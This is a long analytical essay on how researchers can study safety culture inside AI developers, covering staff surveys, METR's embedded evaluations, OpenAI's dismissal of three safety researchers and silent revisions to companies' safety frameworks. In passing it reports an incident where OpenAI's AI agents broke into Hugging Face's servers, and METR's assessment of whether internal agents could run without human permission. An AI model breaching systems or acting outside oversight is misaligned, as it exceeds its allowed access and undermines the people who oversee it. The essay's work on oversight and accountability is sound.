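The survey closest to a study of safety climate at AI developers comes from an outside nonprofit, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which works to protect employees who raise concerns. AIWI developed the anonymous survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, and takes five minutes, plus ten for an optional extension. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise and through which channels, what stops them from speaking up, and how their companies evaluate concerns.

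An anonymous survey has to keep out people who only pretend to work at these companies. AIWI recruits through channels that give a first indication of who someone is, and it checks for odd patterns in how people move through the questionnaire. It also asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and it removes contradictory responses after collecting the data. These checks should stop most casual impostors but would be less effective against a former employee, who would also know the answers to the insider questions.

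The checks also conflict somewhat with the promise of anonymity. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The metadata may be harmless, but employees who fear exposure are likely to notice the contradiction. Recruitment may also bias the results, since people who trust a whistleblowing organization enough to answer are probably more worried than their colleagues.

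In June 2026 AIWI was still promising a report, and it does not appear to have published any results by early December. Once published, the results could show which barriers to speaking up insiders describe. The survey is less suited to tracking change at any one company, because respondents can leave out their employer's name and AIWI says it doesn't compare companies. Without some kind of code to match each person's answers across waves, researchers could not tell whether any change in a second wave came from people changing their minds or from different people volunteering.

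Developers can reach their own staff more easily, but they also choose the questions and interpret the answers. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. In a May 2026 review, METR, which had access to some non-public material, concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the framing was a problem, and the answer options were too coarse. METR added that in its own earlier research it had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys.

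Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. This would hardly matter in a sample of thousands, but it can in a small one. Suppose a company asks 12 people whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and 11 say no while one skips the question. Reporting "none of 12" hides the possibility that the person who skipped it was unsure or would have said yes, and that person may be the one a researcher most needs to talk to. Even if all 12 had said no, up to about 22 per cent of all staff could still think otherwise, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

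METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Its criticisms would also apply to questions about safety norms. Loyal staff may be inclined to answer yes to "Do we test our models adequately?", and a yes-or-no answer can't show a gradual decline. Asking "How many of the planned tests had your team finished when the last model launched?" leaves less room for loyalty to affect the answer, and a count can show a difference of even one test.

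Anthropic has shown that it can survey staff on a much larger scale. In October 2026, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults. The samples were 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Ninety-one per cent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then.

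The survey was run once, and its main findings are about AI progress, productivity and jobs. They don't show whether staff would delay a launch over an ambiguous test result, or whether staff think their managers would. The survey had 1,334 replies. With that many in each of two waves, Anthropic would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support for a norm from 70 to about 65 per cent. Adding five questions on safety norms to a survey that staff already answer would take very little extra effort.

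Anthropic has also collected the details that a panel study needs. Its *Claude at Work Survey*, an earlier questionnaire about how staff use its models, asked for their name, team and start date. The company could have used these to survey the same people a year later and separate newcomers from veterans. Instead, the survey asked staff to recall how much of their work had involved AI 12 months before. People can probably remember that roughly, but they would find it much harder to remember how readily they would have delayed a launch. Employees who have to give their names may also not want to answer a question about delaying launches.

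## Who has been let inside AI developers, and on what terms

An AI developer can survey its own staff whenever it likes, but outsiders need the company's permission to run a survey, sit in on launch meetings or read old chat messages. Companies seldom give that permission, though a few researchers have received it and others have learned a good deal without it.

### Why companies refuse and staff keep quiet

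Trade secrets are the most obvious reason for refusing access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Visitors are also a security risk, because every extra laptop and login gives a thief another way in.

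Companies talk less about the risk of lawsuits. If an engineer tells an ethnographer that the team rushed a test, and the model later causes harm, the ethnographer's notes could end up in court. Researchers can't fully prevent this. Boston College promised former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland that their interviews would stay confidential until they died, but American courts ordered the college to hand over some of the recordings for a police investigation. California's Senate Bill 53 adds to developers' legal risk. It now requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, so a field note about a skipped test might be evidence of a legal breach.

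Concern for reputation also discourages developers from letting researchers in. A developer that admits a researcher and gets a mixed report may look worse than a rival that nobody has studied. This is a reason to approach several companies at once.

Staff have their own reasons to keep quiet. Confidentiality agreements are standard, and until 2024 OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped these terms after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on them in Vox. But equity discourages criticism even without such a clause, because employees with most of their savings in company shares lose money if they damage its reputation. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers, but it doesn't cover telling a sociologist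 that launch reviews have become a formality.

Leaving out names does little to hide people in small teams. Suppose a researcher quotes "an engineer who joined in 2024 and tests models for biological risks". A company of 2,000 may have a dozen people who do this work, three of whom joined in 2024. If the researcher adds that the engineer used to work in a government laboratory, colleagues will know who it is.

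Following people for years makes it harder to keep them anonymous, because each interview adds a detail that could help identify them. By the third year, a reader may know that an engineer changed teams, went on leave and came back as a manager, and that description will match only one person at the company. Researchers can blur the details or merge several people into one, but they then lose some of the individual histories they followed people to collect. It is probably best to decide before the first interview which details will never appear in print.

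### Studying up

Anthropologists had trouble getting access to powerful people long before there were AI companies. In a 1972 essay, "Up the Anthropologist", Laura Nader urged her colleagues to study people who hold power as well as people who lack it, which she called "studying up". The usual excuses for not doing so were that powerful people don't want to be studied, are busy, are scattered over many places, and can retaliate. Nader replied that anthropologists had overcome difficulties of access all over the world. She also thought the profession was too attached to participant observation, in which the researcher joins in the daily life of the group, and should use documents and interviews where researchers couldn't join in.

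In a 1997 article, Hugh Gusterson, who had studied the Livermore weapons laboratory from outside, recommended "polymorphous engagement", which means meeting people in many settings and collecting material from many kinds of sources, such as interviews, newspapers, official documents and popular culture. No single source needs to be complete. For an AI developer, the sources could include interviews with current and former staff, podcasts where executives talk at length, job advertisements, conference talks, court filings and parties where engineers from rival companies meet.

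Combining partial sources helps most when they would be wrong for different reasons. A resignation letter, an interview with someone who left and a survey by a whistleblowing charity may all agree that standards have slipped, but all three probably come from unhappy people. Podcasts and company blog posts have the opposite bias. If a dissatisfied former employee and a loyal current one independently describe the same change in how launches work, that is stronger evidence than five former employees agreeing. The researcher should note each source's likely bias.

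As at Livermore, this approach still leaves the researcher outside the room when someone proposes to launch without finishing the tests.

### Field studies of people who build AI

From 1986, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent several years in laboratories that built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement by following rules. Most of these laboratories were in universities, and she worked alongside the people she was studying. Her essays appeared after her death as *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001).

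Forsythe noticed that the builders treated knowledge as a substance they could extract from an expert's head and put into a machine. They tended to overlook whatever the expert couldn't state as a rule. Similarly, when she asked about their own work, they told her about writing programs and left out the meetings, messages and advice to colleagues that filled much of their day. These are underlying assumptions in Schein's sense, and she could identify them only because she both heard the builders describe their work and watched them do it.

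Her position was awkward, and it would be familiar to a researcher at an AI developer. The people she wrote about could read and dispute her work, and they had influence over her funding and her next job.

Later researchers have mostly had to rely on interviews. For "Owning Ethics" (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", people whose job is to deal with ethical problems in technology companies. They found that these employees had to work within beliefs already strong in the industry: that talented insiders can settle most questions themselves, that problems have technical solutions, and that ethics has to make business sense. Challenging these beliefs outright would probably have failed, so many ethics owners reframed their concerns to fit them.

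For "Walking the Walk of AI Ethics" (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. Daily practice often did not match company policy. Teams cared most about launching products, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to capture in the metrics companies used to reward people. People who raised problems did so at their own risk. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships ethics workers relied on. These reorganizations are another reason to follow people, or a type of decision, instead of a team.

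"Organization Matters" (2025), by Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li, deals more directly with safety testing. The researchers interviewed 17 people who do red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. Many of the obstacles the interviewees described were organizational rather than technical, with others resisting the work or carrying on as before. The researchers recommended making red-teaming part of the whole development process. A launch norm depends on these relations between testers and everyone else. However, the interviewees came from various organizations, so the study can't show how any one organization was changing.

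Employees can also do the research themselves. "Engaged AI Governance" (2026) describes how a researcher and colleagues at an AI start-up turned the requirements of the European Union's AI Act into concrete tasks. The start-up's developers welcomed some requirements because they matched what the team already wanted, found that existing practice covered others, and regarded the rest as paperwork. An outsider would have had trouble learning this so quickly, since people are more candid about paperwork with a colleague. But an insider can't easily publish that the boss overruled the testers, and may share the assumptions that most need examining. The paper also covers only a small company's response to one law, which is very different from a launch decision at a developer with thousands of staff.

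Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community, though their work is sometimes cited as a study of the culture of AI companies. This community is a network of researchers, donors and online forums with close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some employees of AI developers come from it, so a researcher who knows the community's assumptions can better judge which beliefs new staff bring with them and which they learn on the job.

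None of these studies followed safety norms inside a leading AI developer over a series of launches. Forsythe stayed for years, but she was mainly interested in what her informants took for granted, not in when it changed. The interview studies recorded people's views only once. Several of the researchers published their questions or themes, so someone could interview the same kinds of workers now, though the comparison would be rough because the people and companies would be different.

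### METR's month with four companies

Evaluators from METR have recently seen more of the leading developers than any other outsiders. They went in to study AI systems rather than safety culture, but their arrangements are still the best guide to what these companies will currently accept.

The first assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the aim was to judge whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and unpublished information on how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts could appear, and METR then wrote the public report.

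No company had the right to approve that final report. Each received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies could leave silently at any point before approving the release of their information. METR offered this option partly to build good relations with them, and doing so may well have been necessary to get four competitors to take part in a first attempt.

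A silent exit would do more damage to a study of change than to a single report. Suppose a developer takes part every year but quietly withdraws in the year its safety staff are in revolt. Readers would see a run of fairly good reports with one year missing, and couldn't tell whether the cause was a crisis or a scheduling problem. A panel survey has a similar gap when it loses the people who resign, but here the company chooses which year is missing.

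The redaction terms would also harm a culture study more than an evaluation. METR mentions that several "interesting pieces of color" supporting its main claims were removed from the report without any note. An evaluator can do without such details if the conclusion still holds, but for an ethnographer they may be the finding. A company might, for example, remove as inessential the observation that everyone at a launch meeting looked at the product head before answering a question about safety.

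### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The second arrangement covered one company in more depth. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the project.

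The consultant Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions. In October, while the assessment was under way, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and desks and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

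Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information, and it includes this right in its October 2026 statement of how it approaches risk assessments. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

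Readers therefore know that much of the case is missing and roughly what the missing part concerned, but they can't check it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify, and quotes METR's comment that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about it. For a study of culture, this might have been the most valuable number of the exercise, because it shows what a company's leaders do, whatever they say, when safety work and product work need the same scarce resource. The withdrawal shows that a company can remove a topic after the work has begun. It doesn't by itself show that the number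 was embarrassing, since figures on computing power are also commercially sensitive.

METR's access also produced a small example of what private documents can add. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The two versions don't contradict each other, but the public one sounds more certain. A researcher who could compare the public and private versions of each such report for five years would learn whether the gap between them was growing, which would be decent evidence of how the company's professed values relate to its internal discussions.

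These terms have not become steadily more open. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October 2026 under an older agreement that allowed Anthropic to veto it. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but the agreement gave them less freedom than METR had in the four-company pilot that spring. A researcher should expect to negotiate each project separately, even with a company that gave someone else good terms six months earlier.

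### What a study of culture would need besides

Several things that a culture study depends on were missing, though it would be unfair to criticize METR for this, since it set out to measure risk and research speed.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. The list includes training metrics, benchmark scores, forecasts and interviews with relevant staff, but not launch meetings, where METR could have watched people make decisions. Interviews can pick up a change in working habits. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each could take up to two days to build, and that they now tried many more ideas with AI's help. An interviewer interested in culture would also have asked whether people used to skip safety tests, whether they run them now,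 and who reads the results.

Time was also short. The invented developer from the earlier example made four launch decisions between March and September, so an eleven-week visit during that period would have covered one or two of them, too few to tell a habit from an exception. Two shorter visits a year apart would have the weaknesses of any pair of snapshots, so a study of launch norms needs either a long stay or a standing right to return whenever a launch approaches.

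Interviewees also have to be chosen more carefully. To estimate how fast a company is improving its models, an evaluator can reasonably talk to the people who know most about it. To find out what staff take for granted, a researcher also needs to talk to junior engineers, product managers, people who lost an argument and people who recently left. If the company supplies the list of names, it will probably pick people who speak well, even if it doesn't mean to deceive anyone.

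There is precedent for asking about fear. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models and requested details on whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). The question was sensible, but the company answered it. A "no" could mean that nobody had a serious concern or that nobody dared to raise one, so a culture study would have to ask the employees.

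### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, made the risk to people who talk to outsiders much less hypothetical. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026 and linked them to the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

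OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why it fired them. The company cited a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). OpenAI gave few other details.

The three researchers denied wrongdoing in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that the reason OpenAI gave for firing him concerned how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove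 sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right, but both call for the same precaution when planning interviews. If OpenAI is right, experienced staff who dealt with outsiders crossed a line that the company considers clear. If the researchers are right, official permission to talk to an outsider did not protect them. A general assurance that "staff may speak to the research team" is therefore not enough. Participants need a written list of what they can discuss, and a promise to honor it from someone senior enough to keep that promise.

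According to Bot Mutiny, the researchers also wrote in the letter that the company's messages about the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been integral to working there until the week before. If this is accurate, a norm of open disagreement weakened within days. But the researchers had strong reasons to see it that way, and they no longer worked at the company. The colleagues who could confirm or deny it would now be the most nervous about being interviewed.

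Refusals to be interviewed can be evidence of a change in culture. Suppose a researcher invites 40 people to an interview every autumn, and 10 decline in the first year and 22 in the second. Staff may now see talking as riskier, perhaps because of a recent reminder from lawyers, even if the 18 who accept sound as relaxed as before. They may also just be busier that autumn, so the invitation should include a way to give a reason anonymously. Researchers rarely publish refusal rates in this much detail, but the rates are easy to record.

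### Access that a law requires

Boeing had little choice about admitting outside reviewers. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered by law in 2020 that an expert panel review the safety culture of manufacturers like Boeing, which certify parts of their own aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. The panel's members came from government, unions, airlines, industry and universities. One of them, Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the second crash.

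The panel worked for about a year and reported in February 2024. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, held over 250 interviews and met employees at six company sites. Its main finding on culture was a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the organization. Employees also doubted whether Boeing's channels for reporting safety problems would protect them from retaliation. Someone who read only the company's documents would have missed these problems, because many of the documents professed the right values.

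The timing makes the evidence more convincing. The experts began work in early 2023, and a panel covering an unused door blew out of a 737 MAX in flight on 5 January 2024. Most of what they heard about fear and confusion therefore couldn't have been hindsight about that accident, though they did know about the two crashes.

The Boeing review was unusually detailed, but it covered only one point in time, which limits its use for studying change. A law can make a company open its files and release its staff for interviews, but it can't make the staff candid, and people who doubted Boeing's promises about retaliation may have doubted the panel's too. It also took two crashes to get the law passed. A comparable panel for AI developers would be much more useful if it started before a disaster and asked the same questions every two years.

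Illinois has come closest to this for AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a state law signed in July 2026 is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Annual audits would at least provide a series of observations over time. If auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, they could discover decoupling, such as a required test that teams regularly skip. They would be less likely to notice if teams ran the test but didn't take the result seriously.

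Year-on-year comparison won't be possible until 2029, and the first audit will have no baseline from before the law. Companies usually tidy up before an auditor arrives, so a researcher who wants to know whether the law changed anything has to collect evidence in 2027. How much outsiders learn will also depend on how much of each audit becomes public.

Besides being subject to these laws, some companies have made voluntary promises. Anthropic noted in its October update that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever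 it wants. For a long study this problem is practical as well as political, because researchers who lose access in the third year may also lose their most interesting comparison.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI developers, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and companies don't make standardized claims that anyone could verify. Without a standard, an auditor can only offer a judgement. Safety culture is at least as hard to audit, since decades of research haven't produced an agreed definition. Anyone who studies it under a confidentiality agreement should therefore at least publish their questions, their rules for coding events and their criteria for decline, none of which contain trade secrets.

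### Terms to ask for

A researcher who negotiates with an AI developer could start from the terms below. Most of them have a partial precedent.

| Term | What it prevents | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The company may correct facts but can't approve the report | A veto over bad news | METR's four-company pilot |
| Redactions only for categories agreed in advance, each one marked in the text | Removal of embarrassing material as "confidential" | METR's right to disclose redactions at Anthropic |
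| Either side may leave, and the researcher may publish the date | Bad years that vanish from the series | None; the pilot allowed silent exits |
| A fixed list of topics and records, with any withdrawal made public | Topics that disappear midway | METR's disclosure of the dropped compute check |
| Notice of every launch decision, and a seat in the room | Reliance on what people remember | The Navy's admission of researchers to flight operations |
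| The researcher picks the interviewees, and the company doesn't learn who accepted | Hand-picked witnesses and retaliation | None at an AI developer |
| Return visits for at least three years, agreed at the start | Pressure to please the host before each renewal | Pettigrew's long study of ICI |
| No payment, no shares, and disclosure of any job talks | Conflicts of interest | METR's terms at Anthropic |

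No company is likely to accept the whole list, but a culture researcher can offer to give up all access to technical secrets in return for freedom to publish. METR's most informative evidence concerned how Anthropic improves its models, which competitors would like to know. A researcher studying launch norms needs to know who asked for more time and what happened next, and can usually do without the model's design or the size of the training run. The researcher could also accept an embargo, because an account of a launch decision made 18 months ago has little commercial value once the model is obsolete.

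The redaction clause matters more because the findings will contain few real secrets, so most of what a company wants to remove will be material that makes it look bad. The contract should explicitly rule out embarrassment as a ground for redaction and name an outside person, perhaps a retired judge, to settle disputes. That person could start with the four criteria METR applied to Anthropic's redactions in 2025: how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any disagreement between METR and the company. Those redactions were fairly small, and METR considered them reasonable.

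Researchers should also keep a dated copy of every draft with a third party. An earlier version of that 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, which is a good result for a safety review, but outsiders can't tell a problem that the company fixed from one that the reviewer agreed to drop.

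### Does access buy friendliness?

Many critics think that people who depend on a developer's invitation will treat that developer kindly, whatever their contract says. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others have attacked outside evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism. Bot Mutiny notes that a member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague check that person's work.

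METR has been candid about the pressure. In the pilot, it was slow to object to redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Most careful writers would cut such claims. But a researcher who needs to stay on good terms with a developer may come to regard more and more claims as not solidly defensible, which would itself be a small normalization of deviance.

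But METR has criticized its hosts in public. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disputed the company's assessment, calling it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reviewers who only wanted to please Anthropic would have published neither criticism. The November review did agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. That may be correct, but a critic can fairly answer that the review doesn't show what METR would do if it disagreed with the main conclusion.

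A study can be designed to show whether the researchers have become too friendly with the developer. Before the first visit, they can write down which observations would count as decline and give the list to someone outside. A second team with no access can then judge the same period from public records and interviews with people who have left. If the inside team's judgement is always more favourable, that team has either seen reassuring evidence that outsiders can't see or grown too close to its hosts. A third person can read the field notes to find out which. This roughly doubles the cost, but that is better than spending money on three years of fieldwork that nobody believes.

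A researcher's willingness to criticize a developer probably depends more on the length of the contract than on the researcher's character. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. A researcher who needs a new invitation every year faces that risk every year, while one with a signed right to return for three years can publish a harsh first report and still be there for the next launch.

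## What successive versions of safety frameworks show

Developers publish their safety frameworks, so researchers can study them without permission. Developers also revise these frameworks and often publish some account of what they changed. Two consecutive versions show what a company promised before and after a revision, and anyone who doubts a researcher's reading can check the same two documents. Critics usually quote one deleted sentence, but Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counted all the changes and checked how many the developers had disclosed.

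### Tracing commitments from one version to the next

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework versions from twelve developers, nine companion documents, and every changelog or announcement in which a developer described a revision. By July 2026, Anthropic had published nine labelled versions, xAI five and Google DeepMind four, while OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver had published two each. The other five developers had not issued a second version. Zhu traced twelve pairs of consecutive versions in full.

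In nine cases, a developer replaced a file without changing its version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But Meta's version 1.1 of February 2025 covered models that matched the most advanced ones, while a copy from late March, also labelled 1.1, covered only models that exceeded them. Researchers should therefore save a dated copy of every file they cite.

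Zhu's unit of analysis is the commitment, a statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu looked for each earlier commitment in the later version and recorded whether the developer had retained, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Zhu coded commitments with no earlier counterpart as added. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu coded it as weakened and flagged it as mixed.

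A change counts as material if it alters at least one of six dimensions. The table shows a weakening in each dimension of this invented policy: "An outside laboratory will test every new model before release. We will publish the full results and will not release a model that fails."

| Dimension | Invented later wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | "every new flagship model" |
| Threshold or trigger | "once a year" instead of "before release" |
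| Actor | "our own staff will test" |
| Strength of obligation | "may test" |
| Scope of disclosure | "publish a summary" |
| Consequence | "will add safeguards to a model that fails" |

Zhu then classified each material change by what a reader would learn from the developer's own account of the revision alone. A change is announced if the reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment or its general area but not the direction or substance, and silent otherwise. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months and now promises one every twelve. Zhu coded this as partially announced because the changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions would be less frequent.

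The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. With *M* material changes, of which *P* are partially announced and *S* are silent, it has two forms:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

The strict rate treats a vague mention as no mention, while the lenient rate gives the developer credit for it.

### One revision worked through

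Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 in September 2025. Zhu traced 33 commitments from the old version and found 32 material changes. Google DeepMind had weakened, removed or relocated 17 commitments, strengthened 7 and added 8. In its announcement, the company identified 8 of these changes, partially announced 11 and did not mention 13. The strict rate of silent change, which includes partially announced changes, is therefore 24 of 32, or 75 per cent. The lenient rate, which includes only unmentioned changes, is 13 of 32, or 41 per cent. On the strict measure, all 17 changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment were silent, compared with 4 of the 7 that strengthened one.

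One of the 17 is about AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", which version 3.0 changed to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In the announcement, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions, but did not mention removing the number and the baseline years from this one.

It is debatable whether the new threshold is weaker. "Substantially" could mean one and a half times, in which case the company would have to act earlier than before. But outsiders could have tried to check a doubling against a fixed baseline, and the new wording gives them no figure to check. The sentence's opening also changed from "can or has been used" to "has been used". This narrows the threshold more clearly, because a model that could speed up research no longer meets it until someone has used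 it that way.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two versions and found other changes. Version 2.0 named three councils with a role in oversight, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.0 also lets Google DeepMind consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

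Seven months later, Google DeepMind mostly moved in the other direction, strengthening ten commitments and weakening six in version 3.1. A researcher who had compared only versions 2.0 and 3.0 might have reported a trend toward weaker commitments.

### How much developers leave out

Eight of the twelve traced pairs come with an account of the revision that Zhu could compare with the text.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
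|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
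| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

On the strict reading, 252 of the 392 changes (64 per cent) were silent, and on the lenient reading 118 were. Three long revisions supply over 60 per cent of the changes, but they don't explain the strict result, because the unweighted average of the eight strict rates is similar, at 66 per cent.

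The unit of counting matters more. If a researcher splits one commitment into three, a single vague line in a changelog leaves three silent changes instead of one. Zhu therefore also counted by section, treating a section as announced if the account identified any change in it. The strict rate dropped to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. Counting by section is closer to the experience of someone who wants to know which parts of the document to reread, while the count of individual commitments better reflects that of someone who relies on one particular promise.

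Longer accounts are not necessarily more informative. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words and explains at length why the company loosened its commitment to pause training unilaterally. It does not mention that Anthropic also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The strict rate was lower where developers listed more separate items, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

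A redline is a marked-up copy that shows every edit, though readers still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines. It has done so for five of the eight revisions in the corpus, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu traced one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries published with it left two unclear or unmentioned.

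The silent revision rate doesn't cover companies that explain none of their revisions. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate, even though its readers had the least help understanding what changed. Comparisons between developers should show such companies separately instead of leaving them out.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policy documents on its AI Policy Watchtower, including edits that the companies did not announce. The log is useful for finding cases, and it may preserve evidence of wording that a company has since replaced. The log alone can't establish what share of edits went unannounced, because that also requires a count of the announced ones.

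### Which way the changes go

Across all twelve traced pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated them. When Zhu leaves out any one developer, the share stays between 67 and 78 per cent, and without the mixed cases it is 70 per cent. A later section covers the separate question of whether weaker commitments mean lower standards.

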